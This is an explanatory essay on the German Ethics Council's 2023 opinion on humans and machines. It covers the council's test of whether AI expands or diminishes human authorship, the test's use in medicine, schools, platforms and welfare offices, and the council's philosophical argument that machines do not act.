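# The German Ethics Council's 2023 opinion on humans and machines, and what it says about AI risk

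## What the council was asked and what it published

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) is an independent body of experts that advises Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, and the federal government on ethical questions raised by science and technology. On 20 March 2023 it published *Mensch und Maschine* ("Humans and Machines"), a 402-page opinion on artificial intelligence (AI). "Opinion" is the council's term for a full advisory report. The council's central question was whether handing tasks to machines expands or diminishes human authorship, meaning a person's capacity to act for their own reasons and answer for what they do. It examined this question in medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. Later that spring, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies warned publicly that the technology could wipe out humanity. It is debatable how far the opinion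 helps with dangers on that scale, not least because the council published it before those warnings.

### The council and what its opinions can do

The German Ethics Council's legal basis is the Ethics Council Act, in force since 1 August 2007. Under the act, it pursues questions of "ethics, society, science, medicine and law" that come with research and development, "in particular in the field of the life sciences". AI fits the general part of that mandate better than the part about life sciences. Most of the council's work relates to medicine, and its topics in 2020 included germline editing, care robots and the allocation of COVID-19 vaccines.

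The act provides for 26 members. The President of the Bundestag appoints them for four years, half on the Bundestag's proposal and half on the government's, and can reappoint each of them once. Members may not sit in a federal or state parliament or government, and they take no instructions from anyone. Their independence still depends partly on who proposes them, and political parties choose the candidates. According to a count by the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group critical of genetic engineering, the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats named 23 of the 26 members of the first council, in 2008, and the three opposition parties named one each. The CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats governed together at the time and held most of the Bundestag, so the count does not apply to later councils.

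The council that wrote about AI took office in 2020. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2020* (2021), Bundestag President Wolfgang Schäuble appointed 24 members on 30 April, 13 of whom had served in the previous term. Four weeks later they elected Alena Buyx, who works on the ethics of medicine and research, as chair. Her three deputies were the lawyer Volker Lipp, the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the neuroscientist Susanne Schreiber. When the opinion appeared, the council listed 22 members, among them lawyers, physicians, philosophers, natural scientists, several theologians and a Protestant regional bishop. The council relied on outside experts for much of the computer science, and it thanks the computer scientist Ute Schmid, for instance, for her help with the technical passages.

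The council's opinions are not binding. It sends them to the Bundestag and the government "for their information" before publication, and the act governing the council requires neither to answer, debate or act on them. Any influence they have comes from their arguments, the standing of the people who sign them, and the fact that politicians sometimes ask for the council's view. Politicians did so often in those years. Health minister Jens Spahn asked for its view on immunity certificates on the day Schäuble appointed its members, and in late 2021 the federal government and the state premiers jointly requested a paper on compulsory vaccination.

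The council adopts its texts by majority vote, and members who disagree can attach a dissenting statement. In the September 2020 opinion on immunity certificates, the council split into two camps and printed both positions, naming the members behind each. The table of contents of *Humans and Machines* lists no dissenting statement, even though the philosophers, theologians and scientists on the council take a position in it on what separates people from machines.

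### The request and the hearing

In October 2020, Schäuble asked the council for a multidisciplinary opinion on the ethical questions of the relationship between human and machine. The Bundestag had set up two study commissions, one on AI and one on vocational training in the digital workplace. The AI commission, made up of members of parliament and outside experts, handed over its final report on 28 October after about two years of work. Bitkom (2020), the association of Germany's digital industry, welcomed the report as a reference work and a survey of what politicians could do to support the technology. The council's opinion was meant to underpin this policy survey by addressing more basic questions.

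The council's working group took the wording of the request literally and set itself four main questions. It wanted to know which differences between people and machines matter ethically; where the two are growing more alike and how this affects people's picture of themselves; what history and values lie behind the relationship; and what part concepts such as intelligence, reason, autonomy and responsibility play in judging autonomous systems. Harm could come up under any of these questions, but none is about how large the harm from AI could become or how likely it is.

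The philosopher Judith Simon led the group as its speaker. Nida-Rümelin also represented the project publicly, and Buyx introduced him as a speaker of the group too when the council presented the opinion. Carl Friedrich Gethmann, a philosopher whose term on the council ended in February 2021, stayed in the group as an outside expert.

On 25 February 2021 the group held an online public hearing to learn about the state of the technology. The transcript, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (2021), opens with Buyx welcoming a new member, Armin Grunwald, the head of the Bundestag's office of technology assessment. Four researchers then gave talks, including Matthias Bethge on machine learning and its potential for disruption, Tanja Schultz on the interaction of people and machines, and Stefan Remy on AI in neuroscience.

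Ulrike von Luxburg, who holds a chair in the theory of machine learning at Tübingen, spoke first, and her talk bears most on the later argument about risk. She explained machine learning as a search. Someone defines a task, such as recognising skin cancer, and supplies images that a doctor has already sorted into healthy and diseased. The algorithm then searches a very large space of mathematical functions for one that sorts those images correctly. She explained the surprising moves of a Go program the same way. The computer searches differently from a human and finds something no human would have tried, and astonished onlookers credit it with intelligence.

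The council had told her beforehand that it was interested in strong AI, meaning AI with real mental states and insight. She answered that she saw no intelligence in current systems, and that she wanted attention to go to the urgent problems AI already had rather than to what might happen some day. Her examples were bias and fairness. A system trained on newspaper texts completed "man is to surgeon as woman is to" with "nurse", and she doubted that any technical fix could remove such prejudice entirely.

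Von Luxburg had opened with autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as the bad extreme of what AI makes possible. She also pointed out that AI, unlike nuclear technology, needs no large laboratory, so in principle anyone with a computer science degree can use it. But her specialist advice to the council at the start of its work, two years before OpenAI released its model GPT-4 to the public, was to attend to present problems.

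The council spent most of 2021 on COVID-19, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2021* (2022). It issued three quick recommendations on vaccination and was preparing a longer opinion on pandemics, while another group worked on suicide. After the hearing, the AI group continued to consult experts. It held a second hearing, behind closed doors, with Ute Schmid and Inge Molenaar on AI in schools, and took advice from Matthias May on diagnostic software and from two legal scholars. The text was finished about two years and five months after Schäuble's letter.

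### What the opinion contains

The opinion has three parts. The first, about a hundred pages long, lays the foundations. It covers the history of AI and how it works, followed by a long philosophical chapter on intelligence, reason, action and responsibility, and a chapter on how people and their technology shape each other. The council says it deliberately did not focus on the law, although the European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time.

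In the second part, the council applies these ideas to four fields, chosen because AI had already changed them deeply or might soon do so. Each field's chapter ends with recommendations.

| Field | First page | Examples the council discusses | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 190 | Cancer diagnosis; chatbots in psychotherapy | 9 |
| Schools | 219 | Tutoring software; monitoring of classrooms | 11 |
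| Public communication | 251 | How platforms select and moderate posts | 10 |
| Public administration | 298 | Decision software in social services; predictive policing | 9 |

The opinion has no chapter on weapons, which von Luxburg had put at the top of her list of bad uses. It also has none on work, although one of the two study commissions behind the request had dealt with vocational training.

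The third part covers ten topics that cut across the fields and makes one recommendation on each, bringing the total to 49. The first topic is the council's main question, whether AI expands or diminishes what people can do. The next three are AI as a source of knowledge and predictions, the treatment of individuals as members of a statistical group, and the loss of human skills. The fifth and sixth are how to protect privacy from surveillance and how to make data available for the common good. The seventh covers critical infrastructure, dependency and resilience, and the eighth covers path dependency and misuse. The ninth is bias and discrimination, and the last covers transparency together with control and responsibility.

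Readers without German can follow the conclusions but only part of the reasoning. The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023), copyrighted 2024, is an English translation of the executive summary with the recommendations. That summary takes up 67 of the original's 402 pages. In July 2026 the council was still promising on the report's web page to translate the full text "in due course". The philosophical chapter, on which much of the later dispute depends, therefore exists in English only as short numbered paragraphs.

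### Spring 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, when the council's project was already two years old. In the opinion's introduction, the council cites the debates about ChatGPT as a sign that society needs to think harder about humans and machines. In the technical summary, it names the program as an example of software whose texts often pass for human writing. These passages read like additions to an existing plan, since the working group's questions date from 2020.

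GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023. The council's bibliography lists web sources consulted as late as 10 March, so the council finished the manuscript around the time GPT-4 appeared. It presented its work to the press in Berlin on 20 March. Buyx (2023), in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, the prepared statements for the press conference, gave the main result as a rule that AI must expand human flourishing, not diminish it, and must not replace human beings. The headline of the press release by the Deutscher Ethikrat (2023) made the same point. Buyx, Nida-Rümelin and Simon spoke about doctors losing their skills, hate and polarisation on commercial platforms, welfare decisions and the misuse of technology. Their statements do not mention extinction or the prospect of machines that nobody can stop.

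Two days later, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, also American, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Members of the council later replied to both warnings outside the opinion, which had been published before either. The opinion could still have addressed the worry behind them, which was much older than 2023, but whether it should have is a separate question.

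In discussions of that worry, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which in the spring of 2023 were GPT-4 and its nearest rivals. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to very large numbers of people or to society as a whole. Human extinction would count, as would an engineered pandemic or the collapse of a country's power grid. Loss of control is a narrower term. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a review of the research by a large international group of experts, uses it for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people find control very hard or impossible to regain. Catastrophe can also result from deliberate misuse, in which a human being stays in charge throughout.

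None of the three terms appears in the opinion's headings. The heading of the tenth overarching topic does include "control", but the council uses the word in a more ordinary sense, to mean that the people and institutions using an opaque system can supervise it and take responsibility for its results.

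## How the council judges AI: does it expand or diminish human authorship?

The council judges an AI system by how delegating a task to it affects people's options. It uses three terms, expansion, diminishment and replacement, which it calls an analytical matrix. Expansion and diminishment describe whether people can do more or less than before. Replacement describes how much of a task the machine takes over, from one step of a diagnosis to a therapist's entire job. Replacing people completely at a dreary task can leave everyone better off, while a system that takes over almost nothing can still weaken the judgement of the doctor who uses it.

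Options matter to the German Ethics Council because authorship depends on them. The council treats freedom and responsibility as two aspects of authorship that depend on each other, so more choice does not automatically mean more authorship. For example, a social media feed offers users a huge amount of material, but the council counts it as a loss when they find it hard to stop scrolling. The council considers only people's authorship because it holds that machines do not act.

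### How the test works

The council explains its test in running prose. As a list of steps, it comes to this:

1. Name the task that people are handing to the machine, and say how much of it the machine takes over.
2. Find out whose options grow and whose shrink, and include the people about whom the system produces results.
3. Look for effects that build up slowly, such as lost skills, dependence and the habit of accepting what the machine recommends.
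4. Check that some person or institution can still answer for the result.

The German Ethics Council wants scrutiny to increase with the amount of human work a system replaces. Schools should evaluate a teaching system more rigorously the more of the teacher's work it replaces, and doctors owe patients more explanation the more of their treatment relies on software. A system can also take over more work over time. The council describes an algorithm that calculates a patient's risk of dying during an operation. When it serves as an early warning, it expands what the anaesthetist can do. The council then imagines a later version that also adjusts the dose of anaesthetic by itself. The calculation is much the same, but the hospital has delegated a different task and would have to assess again whether the system expands or diminishes human authorship.

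To judge an AI system, the council mainly has to find out whose authorship it expands and whose it diminishes. A manager who buys software to sort job applications exercises his own authorship, since he has chosen a means to his purpose. Nearly every AI system would pass if the council considered only people like him, so it asks above all about the people the system is used on. When a bank leaves lending decisions to software, the loan applicant becomes the object of a "decision" by a system that appears in the role of a subject. Staff can also lose authorship, because the program offers only the alternatives its designers foresaw. But good software can expand a loan officer's authorship by giving her better information and better reasons. In the press statements that Buyx introduced, Judith Simon warned that wider options for some people can go along with narrower ones for others.

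The slow effects are harder to deal with. The council describes three ways technology can shrink people's options without anyone intending it. People come to depend on a system and then have to keep it running, they adapt their behaviour to its settings, and older ways of doing things disappear, as when an everyday service assumes that everyone owns a smartphone. Replacement, by contrast, is a decision that somebody makes and can explain.

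The German Ethics Council acknowledges that data can hardly support the fear that people will gradually think and act to the specifications of their software. It also warns that people may discover such a shift too late, in the worst case after a point of no return, and that anyone who raises the alarm early will be accused of exaggeration or hostility to technology. This makes the test hard to apply, because when a hospital or ministry has to choose a system, the slow effects are the ones it knows least about. The council would treat the choice as provisional, and recommends that whoever introduces AI promptly evaluate its real consequences and adapt the system to them, though this helps only while the hospital or ministry can still change course.

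### Automation bias and responsibility

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, develops slowly and comes up in every part of the opinion. The council suspects that it arises because people regard data and calculation as objective and human judgement as subjective. It says the bias is particularly strong when a forecast is very uncertain and a mistake would be grave, which is when checking matters most. Staff may also go along with the machine because they are short of time, have got used to it, or want to protect themselves if the case ends up in court.

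Automation bias can defeat a rule meant to keep decisions in human hands. A welfare office may require that software only make recommendations and that a trained official decide. But if the official approves every recommendation, the software in effect determines the outcome, while she remains responsible for it. She often can't check the statistical patterns behind a recommendation. The council calls this a hollowing out of authorship, and it can happen even when no one loses their job to a machine.

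American courts and prison services that use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, receive a warning label with its forecasts. The council notes that nobody has yet established whether the warning works. It prefers measures that change what the official has to do, and the most interesting is in its chapter on public administration.

The council holds responsible the people who operate a system or decided to delegate the task to it, because they made that choice deliberately and can answer for it. The people affected must also be able to find out how the decision about them was made. In its overarching recommendations, the German Ethics Council goes further and requires that any technical process end with a person who has the power to decide and the duty to take responsibility. Someone who signs off on the result but cannot realistically disagree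 with the machine would not meet that requirement.

### Medicine: provide the better tool, keep the doctor

Cancer diagnosis is the clearest case of AI expanding human authorship. Around 71,400 people in Germany develop breast cancer each year, and their chances depend heavily on early detection. The first programs for reading mammograms raised so many false alarms that they were not widely adopted. Newer ones use machine learning, and the German Ethics Council cites international studies in which they cut false alarms by 5.7 per cent in the United States and 1.2 per cent in Britain, and achieved better results than specialists alone. An earlier diagnosis gives the patient more options, because some treatments, such as surgical removal of the tumour, are possible only before the cancer has spread. Ideally, the doctor also has more time to talk to her.

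A radiologist who reads fewer images herself gets less practice, so her skill may decline and she becomes more likely to follow the program blindly. The program's design can reduce or increase this risk. The council describes a hospital device that checks for bleeding in the brain and reports only "yes" or "no". It would like the device to also give probabilities, the location of the bleeding and possible causes, so that the doctor can test her own judgement against them. The council thinks the device could be a sensible second reader.

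The council concludes that where careful studies have shown an AI application to be better than conventional treatment, all the relevant groups of patients must have access to it. It also concludes that completely replacing doctors would endanger patients, and that a staff shortage does not justify it. Both conclusions fit the test of whether AI expands or diminishes human authorship. Patients would lose an option without the better tool, and without a doctor they would lose the person who plans, oversees and answers for their treatment.

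They fit less well when the better tool is opaque. The council accepts that doctors use plenty of equipment whose inner workings they only partly understand, as long as suitable bodies can check it. It is stricter about systems that recommend decisions with grave consequences for a patient's survival or quality of life. Doctors may not use these systems for such decisions unless their basic workings can be explained. So if a program outperformed every specialist and nobody could explain how, the duty to provide it would conflict with the ban on using it. The council calls for a broad public debate about where the ban should apply, which leaves the most difficult cases unresolved.

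The ban on full replacement is also hard to maintain in psychotherapy, where it has already happened in part. Anyone can download a chatbot that offers exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Such apps reach people who would otherwise get help too late or never, and some users tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a person. The German Ethics Council also warns that quality control is poor, that some users may believe a human therapist is replying, and that most of the bots suggest a crisis line to someone with suicidal thoughts but have no connection to the emergency services.

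Supporters of the apps say that they are better than nothing where no therapist is available. The council acknowledges this argument but rejects staff shortages as a justification for replacing doctors. But for a patient with no therapist, the app replaces nobody, so comparing it with a good doctor doesn't address her situation. The council's better reply is that if health systems eventually come to regard the apps as adequate, they may cut the number of human therapists further. It describes that prospect as controversial and does not claim to know whether it will happen.

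### Schools: the same test, two answers

On schools, the council mainly considers tutoring software, which adapts exercises to a pupil's speed and typical mistakes, and classroom monitoring. It does not discuss ChatGPT's consequences for teaching in detail. The council explains in a footnote that it had finished its substantive work before the program, which soon dominated the subject, came out.

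Classroom monitoring systems use cameras, microphones or other sensors to estimate pupils' attention or even their emotions. A teacher could learn which parts of a lesson failed to hold pupils' attention, but both pupils and teachers would spend the day under observation. The German Ethics Council doubts that today's technology can measure attention and emotion precisely and without systematic bias, and its members agree that using it for this purpose does not seem justifiable at present.

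Council members disagree about whether schools should use monitoring in the future. Some are open to it if research shows that it improves learning and the intrusion on privacy and autonomy stays within acceptable bounds. Others consider the consequences for privacy, autonomy and justice unacceptable in general and want schools to ban it. The recommendation doesn't name the members on either side, unlike the council's 2020 opinion on immunity certificates.

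More evidence would probably not settle this disagreement. The first group weighs a child's privacy against the benefits, so enough benefit could outweigh it. The second group treats privacy as a limit, so evidence of better teaching would not change their view. Both groups can use the test to identify what pupils gain and lose, but it doesn't establish whether a gain in learning can justify a loss of privacy.

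### Platforms: give users somewhere else to go

Social media are the council's main example of sweeping delegation. There are so many posts that companies leave the selection almost entirely to algorithms, which show each user whatever is likely to keep them on the platform. This helps people in some ways. Human moderators, often on precarious contracts, watch executions and child abuse and have seconds to judge each post, and software can spare them some of this. Users also find what they want faster. But the algorithm has already filtered posts for relevance before users can think about what is relevant, and material that provokes strong emotions spreads furthest.

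The council admits that the evidence on filter bubbles, false news and political microtargeting is patchy and sometimes contradictory, but it recommends action because the processes at stake are basic to democracy. Several of its proposals would give choices back to users. It says platforms should offer a version of their content without personalised selection, let people set the criteria for what they see, and give them the option to view positions that go against their stated preferences.

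The most ambitious proposal is a public European platform, which a foundation independent of the state could run and which would have no commercial interest in keeping people online. It is unclear how strongly the German Ethics Council wants it. The chapter on communication says only that "consideration should be given" to it, while a later recommendation on infrastructure speaks of a "pressing need" for independent public platforms. At the press conference, Julian Nida-Rümelin asked whether public infrastructure might be necessary to protect diversity and democracy. Either way, the proposal fits the council's test of whether technology expands or diminishes human authorship. A user who dislikes how a commercial feed works has little choice if everyone she knows is on it, and a second platform would give her an alternative if enough other people used it.

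### Public offices: who has to give reasons?

Austria's employment service developed a system that sorts jobseekers into groups with low, medium and high chances of finding regular work within a set period. The group affects what help they receive. Staff are formally free to move someone to another group, but they have to record and justify the change, which they don't have to do when they accept the software's classification.

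The German Ethics Council thinks that requiring officials to justify every departure from the software's advice creates the wrong incentive. Busy officials tend to choose whatever they don't have to explain, so this duty makes it easier to agree with the software. The council therefore suggests that officials should instead have to give reasons when they follow the advice, for instance by pointing to their own experience or a discussion with colleagues. In its formal recommendation, the council is more cautious and asks only that someone examine whether this reversal would be a suitable precaution.

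The idea would matter most where officials judge whether a child is in danger. According to the council, Germany was still discussing systems to forecast such danger in 2023, though youth welfare offices already used software that documents their cases and builds up the data these systems would need. The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe tried a model that combined signs such as parents' unemployment, mental health, divorce and missed appointments with doctors and dentists, but shelved its final introduction, partly because of protests. In the Netherlands, researchers found that a questionnaire from California, with ten items for neglect and ten for abuse, predicted danger fairly accurately. But studies from New Zealand and the United States found that errors in the underlying data made forecasts imprecise or even discriminatory.

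### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a youth welfare office uses software to screen 1,000 families, 20 of which have a child at risk. The software is right 90 per cent of the time, both for families with a child at risk and for those without. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 families with a child at risk and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980.

| | Child at risk | No child at risk | Total |
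|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the family | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Software does not flag the family | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

If the caseworker visited 116 families at random, she could expect to find two or three of the children at risk. By visiting the 116 that the software flags, she can find 18. A flag raises the chance that a child is at risk from 2 per cent to about 15 per cent, which justifies a visit but is a very poor reason to take a child away. But she has probably heard that the software is "90 per cent accurate", and may well conclude that nine out of ten flagged families are dangerous. If automation bias leads her to treat every flag as proof that a child is at risk, she will be wrong in 98 of the 116 cases.

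Eighteen children also stand to gain, because someone may reach them in time. In the council's terms, this protects the life in which they could become authors of their own actions. The other two children are easy to overlook. They are in the 884 families the software did not flag, where the risk is about one in 440, which gives the office a reason to stop looking at them. Judging the system therefore also requires asking about the people it does not flag.

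A wrongly flagged family gains little, and it gets a visit, a file and perhaps the suspicion of its neighbours. If the caseworker talks to the parents and closes the case, the loss is small, and the council would add a right to inspect the decision and object to it. The loss is large if the flag affects later decisions about the family. False alarms can also fall more heavily on some families than others. The council warns against relying on predictors such as social assistance, single parenthood or earlier contact with child protection services without looking at the circumstances behind them. Suppose that 200 of the 980 safe families live on social assistance, and that the software wrongly flags 60 of them but only 38 of the other 780. The table doesn't change, and the software is still right 90 per cent of the time overall, but a safe family on social assistance now has a 30 per cent risk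 of a false alarm, against about 5 per cent for other safe families.

The example also shows a gap in the proposal about giving reasons. Under the Austrian rule, the caseworker would have to write a justification for each of the 98 families she wanted to clear. Under the council's reversal, she would have to write one before acting on a flag, which protects those families. But the council does not say whether she is also following the software when she leaves the 884 unflagged families alone. If she is, she would have to write hundreds of explanations, which would worsen the time pressure that feeds automation bias. If she is not, the rule would not help the two children whom the software missed. An office that tried the idea would have to settle this, perhaps by asking for reasons on a random sample of unflagged cases.

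### "AI must not replace people"

At the press conference, Buyx used the slogan "KI darf den Menschen nicht ersetzen" ("AI must not replace humans"). Nobody could apply it literally, because machines replaced people at many tasks long before AI, and the council does not object to most of that. At the same event, Nida-Rümelin said that AI tools could replace teachers in certain areas, such as learning vocabulary or arithmetic.

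The text of the opinion is much narrower. The German Ethics Council prohibits a complete replacement of human actors "wherever concrete interpersonal encounters are a necessary prerequisite for achieving the objectives of actions". The prohibition therefore applies only if the replacement is complete and the purpose can be achieved only by dealing with another person. A program may take over the first reading of a mammogram, because a doctor still treats the patient. A program that removes spam may replace people entirely, because the task requires no personal encounter. A chatbot that takes over the whole of a difficult course of therapy meets both conditions and is prohibited.

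Much then depends on when an encounter is necessary, and the council's answer varies by field. For schools, the answer follows largely from its idea of education as forming a person who can judge and take responsibility. The council holds that pupils need another person for this. Somebody who wanted schools only to produce good test results might find the teacher replaceable, and exam statistics could not be used to decide which idea of a school is right. In psychotherapy, the answer is partly a matter of fact. The council says that in many cases therapy works only because of the relationship between therapist and client. Researchers can investigate that claim, and the answer may differ between mild anxiety and severe depression.

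Buyx immediately added that the rule only sounds simple and that one has to look closely at the degree of replacement and at who is affected. Still, the short version leads people to look for the wrong thing. In the invented example of the welfare office, the software replaces nobody, and the caseworker still has her job and signs every decision. A reader who knew only the slogan would not object to the software. Any damage would come from the caseworker's habit of accepting the software's output, and would fall on the 98 families who have to live with the decisions.

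### Weighing one person's gain against another's loss

Sometimes the test is enough by itself. Suppose the office in the example had no software before, and its caseworkers found 10 of the 20 children while wrongly investigating 150 families. With the software, they find 18 and wrongly investigate 98. This is better for both the children and the families, and there is little reason to object as long as the staff stay alert. Now suppose experienced caseworkers had already been finding 17 children and wrongly investigating only 40 families. With the software, they find one more child but investigate 58 more innocent families. The council's steps identify everyone involved in that trade-off, but they offer no way to decide whether to accept it.

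The German Ethics Council's remarks on this point suggest two different standards. Its conclusion asks readers to consider such divergent effects, especially on vulnerable groups, and its chapter on administration tells them to weigh the effects on everybody's authorship. Both passages call for balancing. The recommendation on privacy and surveillance is stricter, asking for care to ensure that wider options for some do not harm others, above all disadvantaged groups. Read strictly, this would rule out the screening software in both versions of the story, since some safe families are always harmed. It would also rule out ordinary child protection, which has always involved visits to some innocent parents. The recommendation makes more sense as a warning to look closely at any scheme whose burdens fall mainly on people who are already badly off.

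The council does set one limit on balancing. It points out that under German law, good consequences alone never make an act lawful, because people have unconditional rights to protection. An office could not justify taking a child from a family on a 15 per cent suspicion by showing that the policy does more good than harm on average. Simon made the related point that even if a program puts the probability that someone will commit a crime at 99 per cent, we can never know whether the person in front of us is the one in a hundred. That is a good argument against letting a forecast settle a case, but a weaker one against using forecasts at all, because a caseworker who relies on her intuition can't know this either, and she has usually never counted her mistakes.

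Rights of this kind stop an office from doing certain things to a family, but they don't determine how many unnecessary visits are acceptable to rescue one child. An office sets that rate, intentionally or not, when it decides how readily the software should flag a family. The council doesn't want programmers to make such choices. In its recommendation on discrimination, it says that software developers must not decide which criteria of justice apply. It calls for democratic procedures in which society can discuss the criteria for each context and renegotiate them as often as necessary, and adds that suitable institutions for this still have to be developed.

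## Why the council says machines do not act

In the philosophical third chapter of the German text, the council argues that machines do not act. Because a lending program can't act, the council says, a bank that unfairly turns someone down for a loan can't put any of the blame on the program.

Steps of the argument that belong together are sometimes many pages apart. Put in order, it runs like this:

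1. To act is to change something on purpose, with an intention and under one's own control.
2. To be responsible, one must be able to act, to weigh reasons and to decide differently.
3. Human reason depends on a living body and on a life shared with other people.
4. Software has no intentions and understands nothing, and it lacks the body and the shared life.
5. So software does not act and cannot be responsible for anything.
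6. Responsibility therefore stays with the people who develop, buy and use the software.

In steps 1 and 2, the council mostly defines its terms. Steps 3 and 4 are claims about people and machines that philosophers have debated for decades.

### Action

Someone who slips on the stairs and knocks over a stranger has not acted in the council's sense, because he didn't mean to and couldn't help it. A programmer who makes a careless mistake doesn't intend the harm either, but he was acting deliberately and could have foreseen that his work might cause harm, so the council can still hold him responsible for negligence.

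The German Ethics Council sorts things into three classes: people, other living things, and technical devices. It reserves the word "act" for people, partly to stop the number of supposed actors from growing without limit. Plants and animals respond to their surroundings, but within too narrow a range to count as acting. Technical devices change the world, sometimes very flexibly, but without intending to. When the council first discusses machines, it says only that if they have no purposes, they cannot act in this sense. This is true by definition, so the council still has to show that machines have no purposes. It tries to do so only later, when the chapter discusses minds.

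A footnote about animals poses a bigger problem for the council's argument than the council acknowledges. It mentions that researchers discuss exceptions for some highly developed animals, such as primates and crows. If a crow bends a wire on purpose to fish food out of a tube, it acts, but we wouldn't hold it responsible for taking the food. So a creature can act without being responsible, and perhaps a machine could too. Yet the council writes that machines capable of purposeful, controlled action would also be capable of responsibility, and that people would then have to treat them as persons. This claim is too strong, because we can say that a chess program pursues a goal without having to treat it as a person.

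### Reason and freedom

The crow lacks reason, which the council distinguishes from intelligence. Theoretical reason aims at true judgements, and practical reason at acting well and consistently over a long time. The council names eight abilities that practical reason requires. A person must understand moral words, notice moral differences and feel for others, weigh one good against another, and apply rules flexibly. She must also grasp a complicated situation quickly, judge which kind of case it is, justify her judgement to others, and control her impulses well enough to act on that judgement. The council says software may share some of these abilities, particularly in following rules. But in people the eight abilities depend on one another, so a machine that matched one or two of them would not have even partial practical reason.

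The council's account of freedom draws on the British philosopher Peter Strawson. People resent an injury, feel grateful for a favour, and forgive someone who regrets what he did. They stop resenting an injury when they learn that the person who caused it was severely ill or acting under threat. The council thinks this practice makes sense only if people can normally decide differently, and considers it so basic to human life that no scientific theory could make us give it up. German criminal law similarly does not convict people whose mental condition prevented them from seeing that an act was wrong or from acting on that insight.

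The council notes that some philosophers, most prominently Harry Frankfurt, reject this link and think a person can be responsible even if he could not have done otherwise. It does not pursue the point, and its conclusion about software does not depend on it, because Frankfurt also thought that a responsible person must be able to reflect on his own desires.

### Five questions about responsibility

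The German Ethics Council breaks responsibility down into five questions. One of its own examples, a programming error in a driverless car, shows how they work:

| Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The programmer, who could have foreseen and avoided the error |
| For what? | The faulty code and the injuries it causes |
| To whom? | The road users |
| Before whom? | A court, and the programmer's own conscience |
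| Under which norm? | The duty not to injure others through avoidable mistakes |

The software appears in the second row, as something a person is responsible for, and according to the council it can never appear in the first.

Most real cases would put several names in that first row. The programmer had a manager, the manufacturer decided when to sell the car, and some authority approved it. The council calls this multi-actor responsibility and worries that it will weaken as each of them blames the others. Its five questions help because they make it harder to say vaguely that "the system" went wrong. They help less with the last row, because the council asks who has the authority to choose the norms for dealing with AI but the chapter leaves the question open.

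### Narrow, broad and strong AI

The council holds that whether a machine could ever belong in the first row depends on whether it could have a mind. It therefore distinguishes types of AI by their range of abilities and by whether they have an inner life. Narrow AI simulates human abilities in one domain, such as reading X-rays. Broad AI works across domains and differs from narrow AI in degree. Strong AI would also have mental states, insight and emotions. The council considers this a difference in kind because, in its view, adding more abilities to a program does not produce a mind.

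In the German text, the council cites GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, as an example of AI that was becoming broader, since it could write about almost anything but was confined to language. The council thought that generally intelligent behaviour was still a long way off and would also require a humanoid robot. This passage quickly became outdated. GPT-4, released just before the opinion, could interpret images as well as text. But the council's scheme can accommodate any such advance by classing it as broader AI. Under that scheme, a program that outdid people at every task would still not be strong AI if it felt and understood nothing.

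The German Ethics Council first introduces "strong AI" in the common way, as AI that equals or exceeds human ability, but four paragraphs later it defines the term by mental states. A reader who misses the change will think the council doubts that machines can become as capable as people, when it mainly doubts that they could have minds. It sets aside the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", which usually refer to ability. Whether a machine without a mind could be dangerous is a separate question.

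The distinction made the news in 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom the company later dismissed, claimed that its chatbot LaMDA was conscious. His evidence was essentially that the program talked like someone who was conscious. The main philosophical view the council disputes is that such evidence could be enough to show consciousness.

### Behaviourism, functionalism and the Chinese Room

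The computer scientist Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that if questioners can't reliably tell a machine's written answers from a person's, there is no reason to say the machine thinks any less than a person does. The council traces this to behaviourism, the view that a mental state is only a tendency to behave in certain ways. On this view, being in pain is a tendency to cry out, wince and so on. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam replied by imagining "super-Spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Behaviourism implies that they are not in pain, which is absurd.

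Functionalism does better because it includes internal states. It defines a mental state by its role: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Pain is then whatever state results from injury, produces distress and a wish for relief, and makes one avoid the cause next time. Super-Spartans can have such a state and hide it. Different materials could also play the same role, much as clocks can be made of wood or steel, so a computer could in principle have a mind. Putnam helped develop this view and later gave it up.

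The German Ethics Council relies on two objections, the first from Thomas Nagel. He accepted that mental states can be described by their function but denied that such a description is complete, because experience also feels like something to whoever has it. We could know everything about how a bat finds its way by echo and still not know what that is like for the bat.

The other objection is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. In the council's version, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives numbered questions in Chinese through a slot. The person looks up each number in a table and passes back the matching prepared answer. Those outside may think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but neither the person nor the room understands Chinese. Only whoever prepared the answers does. The council concludes that software likewise has no grasp of meaning.

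The council's version of the Chinese room is weaker than Searle's. In Searle's version, the person follows a long rule book to work out new answers from the shapes of the symbols, as a computer runs a program, whereas the council's person only looks up finished answers. A functionalist can agree that the council's room understands nothing, because a lookup table produces the right behaviour without anything inside that plays the roles of belief, memory or inference. The council's story therefore refutes behaviourism again but does little to challenge functionalism.

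The Chinese Room also fits language models badly, because they compute their answers instead of looking them up in a table someone wrote. The council could say that the understanding still came from the people who wrote the training texts. That may be right, but it is a different argument from the Chinese Room.

### The functionalists' answers

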